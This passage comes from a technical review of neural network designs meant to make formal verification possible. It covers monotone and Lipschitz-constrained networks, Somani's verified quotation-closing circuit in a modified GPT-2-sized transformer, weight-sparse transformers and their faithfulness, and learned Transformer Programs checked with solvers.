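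Forbidding negative weights also rules out some monotone functions. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a negative weight but never decreases, since its slope is 0, then 2, then 1. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) therefore cuts a deep network into two-layer pieces and verifies that each piece is monotone. This is a simple form of compositional verification in which every part has the same guarantee, that it is non-decreasing.

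Most functions aren't monotone, but a network can subtract one monotone network from another. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, bound the difference by running both parts at the two corners. The upper bound is the first part's highest value minus the second part's lowest, and the lower bound is the reverse. This is no longer exact. Their example is 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, whose true range is 0 to 1:

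| First part | Second part | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2·ReLU(x − 1) | −2 to 2 |
| min(x, 1) | ReLU(x − 1) | −1 to 1 |

No other choice gives a width below 2. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is at least the total amount by which the function rises and falls across the box, which here is 1 up plus 1 down. The bounds can therefore be exact only where the function is monotone on the box.

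On small boxes this is often enough. Penalising the width of the bounds during training reduced it from 1.82 to 1.004 times the range found by sampling on one test function, with no loss of accuracy. In eight-layer networks, the bounds were 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN, which optimises linear bounds, and about 20,000 times faster to compute. All the tests were small regression problems, so it is unknown how much accuracy an image classifier would lose.

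*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) trains monotone networks as safety certificates for the separate parts of a larger monotone system, subject to a condition that links the parts.

### One property, fixed in advance

Each of these designs guarantees one kind of property, which the engineer has to choose before training. A Lipschitz bound can't show that a car's network never steers left on a right-hand bend, and a non-negative weight matrix makes the output range easy to compute but gives no other protection against small perturbations. The guarantees also don't depend on what the layers learn. Every layer in a LipNeXt has the same specification, that it doesn't increase the distance between any two inputs, and random orthogonal matrices would also satisfy it.

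Even so, this is arguably the clearest success of compositional design for neural networks. A LipNeXt with more than ten times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition certifies each ImageNet picture in a single run. The proof for each layer doesn't depend on the other layers, so an engineer can replace a layer or add ten more without redoing the proofs for the rest. The interface condition is one number, whereas CoVeNN needs a range for every neuron at the cut.

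Researchers chose these properties because they compose. In two-phase commit, different facts about different parts combined to prove a property that someone needed. Here the parts all have the same guarantee, and combining them gives the whole no further guarantee.

Adding a second property is also difficult. A square matrix that is orthogonal and has no negative entries can only reorder its inputs, so a network that strictly enforced both constraints would have almost nothing left to learn in its weights. Layers that shrink some directions can have non-negative weights and still satisfy a Lipschitz bound, but the bound becomes loose again.

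## Can a transformer be rebuilt so that its parts can be checked?

Proving that a transformer does one particular job correctly requires parts with different roles, not just layers that all share one guarantee, and a solver that can reason about those parts. A solver, such as Z3, is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a given set of equations and inequalities. Solvers work best with linear arithmetic and on/off choices, which are enough to describe a ReLU network, but a standard transformer also contains other kinds of operations.

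### What a solver can't handle

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of hidden values for each token. Its attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can look at. It scores each of those tokens by multiplying the query and the token's key entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head copies a weighted average of information from those tokens.

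The products in attention are hard to verify because both factors depend on the input. If one entry of the query and one entry of the key both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, their product is x², which is never negative. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how verifiers usually bound such a product between planes. At x = 0, where the true product is 0, the planes allow anything from −1 to 1. Multiplying the attention weights by the copied information creates more such products.

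Softmax uses exponentials and a division. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) gives a fast way to find the exact minimum of any weighted sum of softmax outputs when the verifier knows only an interval for each score, so no sound method that uses only those intervals can give a better bound. But the intervals don't include how the scores vary together. For example, if softmax has two scores that are always equal and lie between 0 and 2, each weight is 0.5, but the intervals allow any weight from 0.12 to 0.88.

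Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a token's hidden values and divides them by their standard deviation, which adds a square root and another division.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, replaced each of these operations:

| Component | Replacement |
|---|---|
| softmax | sparsemax, which is piecewise linear |
| products of queries and keys | a short program that chooses which tokens to look at |
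| layer normalisation | multiplication by fixed numbers |
| GELU, a curved relative of ReLU | LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant |

Sparsemax picks the valid set of weights closest to the scores. With two scores that differ by d, the first weight is

ReLU((d + 1)/2) − ReLU((d − 1)/2),

so a solver can treat it like any other pair of ReLUs. Scores of 3 and 1 give weights of exactly 1 and 0, where softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12.

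Somani removed normalisation from a model that already used sparsemax and LeakyReLU and was the size of the smallest GPT-2. Over 5,000 further training steps, he replaced the 25 normalisation steps one after another with fixed scalings, which he could then merge into the neighbouring weights. The model's loss on web text (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token) rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. This was the last of the architectural changes, and sparsemax had already added 0.063 to the loss. The finished model, with its program installed, has a loss about 0.107 above that of an ordinary GPT-2 trained the same way, so on average it gives the right token a probability about 10% lower.

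### Four properties of a circuit

The main task is closing a quotation. The prompt contains an opening quotation mark, single or double, and the circuit has to pick the matching closing mark. Only the scores of these two tokens count. Somani checks four properties over a fixed list of prompts:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit gives the same answer as a short reference program on every prompt.
- **Invariance.** Changing irrelevant parts of the prompt doesn't change the answer.
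- **Edge necessity.** Deleting any connection in the circuit changes the answer on at least one prompt.
- **Robustness.** The answer stays the same if every final hidden value moves by up to a set amount.

Without normalisation, the lead of the right answer is a weighted sum of the final hidden values, so robustness to changes in those values can be calculated with one division. The right answer stays ahead if each value changes by less than the lead divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For example, if the lead is 0.06 and the weights are 1 and −2, each value can change by any amount less than 0.02.

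Somani first tested this on a network with about 8,000 parameters, 32 possible tokens and 128 prompts per task. All four properties held for a three-edge quotation circuit and a six-edge circuit that chose between square and curly closing brackets. The network used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation. When he retrained it, the verifier could no longer prove robustness for half the prompts, although it found no violations. A version without normalisation passed at every size of change he tried, which is one reason he removed normalisation from the larger model.

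### Looking for a circuit in the larger model

Somani first searched the larger model for circuits that training had already produced. He chose each circuit using one set of prompts, tested it on new ones, and then added those prompts to the selection set for the next round.

| Round | Prompts for choosing | New prompts | Quotation circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
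| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit that got everything right in round C had 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so the search had isolated almost nothing. Yet both tasks need the same procedure of finding the opening mark and copying its type. A circuit's size therefore depends on how training happened to spread the behaviour across the network, and a simple task doesn't guarantee a small circuit.

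### Why retraining went around the program

Since the search didn't find a small, exact quotation circuit, Somani built one. He took the two attention heads that seemed to matter most and looked for short programs, based on token identities and positions, that could determine where each head attends. For a given prompt, such a program fixes where the head attends, so the head has no queries or keys and the rest of it is linear.

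After installing the programs, he retrained the whole model to recover its accuracy. Two attempts of 10,000 steps failed to match the reference program exactly. A corrected run matched it, but deleting both programs then changed none of the model's answers. The training loss measures whether the answer is right, so strengthening another path can lower it as well as using the program can. Extra penalties had solved this problem in the small network, after one attempt in which the behaviour moved to a different head, but they didn't solve it at the larger scale.

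Part of the other path existed before retraining. When Somani deleted the two heads from the original model, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so retraining only had to fix the remaining 24.

He then froze every parameter outside the program heads and trained only the matrices those heads use to read and write information. Deleting the heads also removes the effect of these matrices and leaves exactly the network that existed before this training, so training can't build a new path around the programs. Somani recorded a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the frozen parameters so that others can confirm they didn't change. With the heads deleted, the model still gets 1,256 prompts right, the same as before.

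### What the final proof covers

One of the two program heads was unnecessary. The final circuit has three edges, which run from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, then to a single program head, and then to the scores.

| Property | Result on 1,280 prompts |
|---|---|
| equivalence | holds on all 1,280 |
| invariance | holds on all 1,280 |
| edge necessity | deleting any one edge changes 640 answers |
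| robustness to changes of 0.01 | holds on all 1,280; the smallest certified limit is 0.015 |

The whole check took 67 seconds. An earlier encoding needed about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt, so the full list would have taken roughly a week. For each prompt, the fast version uses exact fractions to work out which side of zero each LeakyReLU input falls on. This reduces the circuit to plain arithmetic, with nothing left for the solver to search.

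Because the list of prompts is finite, running the circuit on every prompt would also establish equivalence and edge necessity, apart from rounding. Invariance follows from equivalence, since the program ignores irrelevant text and the circuit always agrees with the program. Only robustness covers infinitely many cases. The compact proofs for toy transformers covered every possible input, whereas Somani's proof covers only prompts he chose. He reports that the solver found a counterexample on a very short input outside the list.

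The proof also covers the circuit only with the rest of the network switched off. In use, the other 143 heads and the remaining layers contribute to the two scores. Somani found that the full model answers all 1,280 prompts correctly, but he didn't prove anything about how the circuit and the rest of the network combine. An assume-guarantee proof would need a bound on what the rest of the network adds. The robustness result could use such a bound if it were below 0.015 for every hidden value, which seems unlikely for components that do nearly all of the language modelling.

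Somani states that he verified a modified model on a declared list, and that the unmodified model may not contain such a circuit. Freezing everything but the new part is probably the most reusable result, because it rules out one kind of failure by construction at any scale.

### Training with almost no connections

Another way to get small circuits is to train a network with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly 0. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to 0. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

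Weights that are exactly zero are useful in a proof because they need no bound, unlike the small weights that a clusterability penalty can leave. An interface condition for a sparse circuit would have to cover only the few neurons connected to it.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performs well with every other component frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Somani's circuit has roughly the same layout.

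Reading a circuit can also show where it will fail. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket over 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

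Gao and colleagues gave no formal proof. Their evidence is that the circuit performs well without the rest of the network, and that the network performs badly without the circuit. The models also keep softmax, GELU and a form of normalisation, so a solver would face the usual obstacles. Somani took an indirect approach, training small ReLU networks to imitate two circuits derived from this work and comparing each imitation with a short program, so his results apply only to the imitations. For counting brackets, he proved that the program matches the imitation on a bounded set of inputs. For quotations, the program had matched all the examples used to choose it, but the solver found an input where the program gave the wrong quotation mark.

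The circuits may also misrepresent the models they come from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then tested the search method on a nonsense task. The "right" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, though the model had no reason to contain one. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. On a kind of prompt that the search hadn't used, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, while many of the circuits gave it almost none. Drori blames the search and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The certified circuits described earlier address this problem, but only for image classifiers.

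Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later studied individual weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model passed. In a matched pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The sparse models are easier to read, but the rules for most of their weights still failed.

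*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In each layer of its small story-writing model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active for any token. For 14 of 15 test prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word, and the median was 12. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 did not lower accuracy if the layer was made about 2.3 times as wide. This method takes much less compute than making the weights sparse, but it doesn't remove the connections that a proof would have to bound.

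### Networks that convert to code

An older idea is to train a network that is a program from the start. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer so that every component corresponds to a few lines of Python:

- Hidden values are a list of named variables, and each component writes to a new one.
- An attention head compares one variable with another by a fixed matching rule. It then copies a value from the closest match, or counts the matches.
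- A feed-forward layer is a lookup table with two inputs.

Gradient descent can't choose directly between discrete options, so training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually narrows each mixture to a single option. The final network and the Python program compute the same function.

On five of seven small tasks, such as sorting or reversing a short list, the programs were more than 99% accurate. They were only 76% accurate at ranking items by frequency. They fell further behind standard transformers as the inputs got longer and the number of symbols grew, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to training, since people can write correct programs for many of these tasks within the same restrictions.

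Code is easier to check than weights. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) checks programs with Z3 and by running them on every short input. One program, which counts how often each symbol appears in a list, was right on every test example but answered six for a list of seven 4s. It had counted correctly, but "seven" wasn't among its possible answers because no training example had needed it. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 lists of up to seven items drawn from six symbols.

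The best programs for three of the nine tasks studied passed every check on short inputs, and those for the other six each failed at least one. The solver was also weaker than exhaustive testing. On one task, it took about 100 minutes for seven-token inputs and hadn't finished after eight hours for eight-token inputs, so the program was run on every input instead.

These checks were monolithic, although the code divides neatly into parts. Another program, which ranks symbols by frequency, shows why the division doesn't help by itself. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. One component correctly counts four 4s, but the final step uses that count to lower the score of 3 by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4, which puts 4 in second place as well. A proof that the counting component is correct wouldn't reveal this error, because nobody has stated what the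 final step should do with the count. The ranking programs have 96 such components and over 2,000 lines of code, and Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm.

Other tools may do better on such code. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate programs from C-RASP into Lustre so that established model checkers can analyse them. C-RASP is a small language that captures what transformers can compute, and Lustre is a language for programs that process a stream of inputs step by step.

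### Is a constrained model good enough to use?

Each of these constraints has drawbacks, and they are greatest for the sparse models. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running these models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they expect that sparse models will never be as efficient. They also cannot yet scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists the same two limits a year later. Transformer Programs have been accurate only on small problems. Given the choice, a company would nearly always use an ordinary model instead of one of these.

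One way to reduce the computation needed is to rebuild only a model's critical functions. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the hidden values of each into those of the other. The sparse model would cover only a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusing harmful requests. In an early test, they changed the value that stood for "double quote" in the sparse model, and the corresponding change in the dense model made it much more likely to close the string with a single quote. Somani's method should in principle take even less computation, since it never encodes the rest of the network and might work on ordinary pretrained models, though he hasn't tried it on one.

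This answers the efficiency objection but leaves two problems. First, the rest of the network can still produce the behaviour by another route, as it did on 1,256 of Somani's prompts. For a critical function, the engineer would have to show that the checked part determines the output. Second, a bridge between the sparse and dense models is only approximate, so a proof about the sparse model would need a bound on the translation error before it applied to the dense one.

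The other problem is specifying what the program should do. Closing a quotation has an obvious specification, but a few lines of ordinary code outside the network could do that job and overrule the network's answer, without rebuilding anything. Installing a program inside the network is worthwhile mainly when the function depends on information that exists only in the hidden values, such as whether a request is harmful, and nobody has a reference program to compare those functions against.

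Some functions may not be separable. Somani planned to install a program for brackets too, but the published result doesn't include one. For behaviour spread across the whole network, he suggests further training that would move it into a designated module while everything else keeps a checkable record of what changed. He leaves this to future work.
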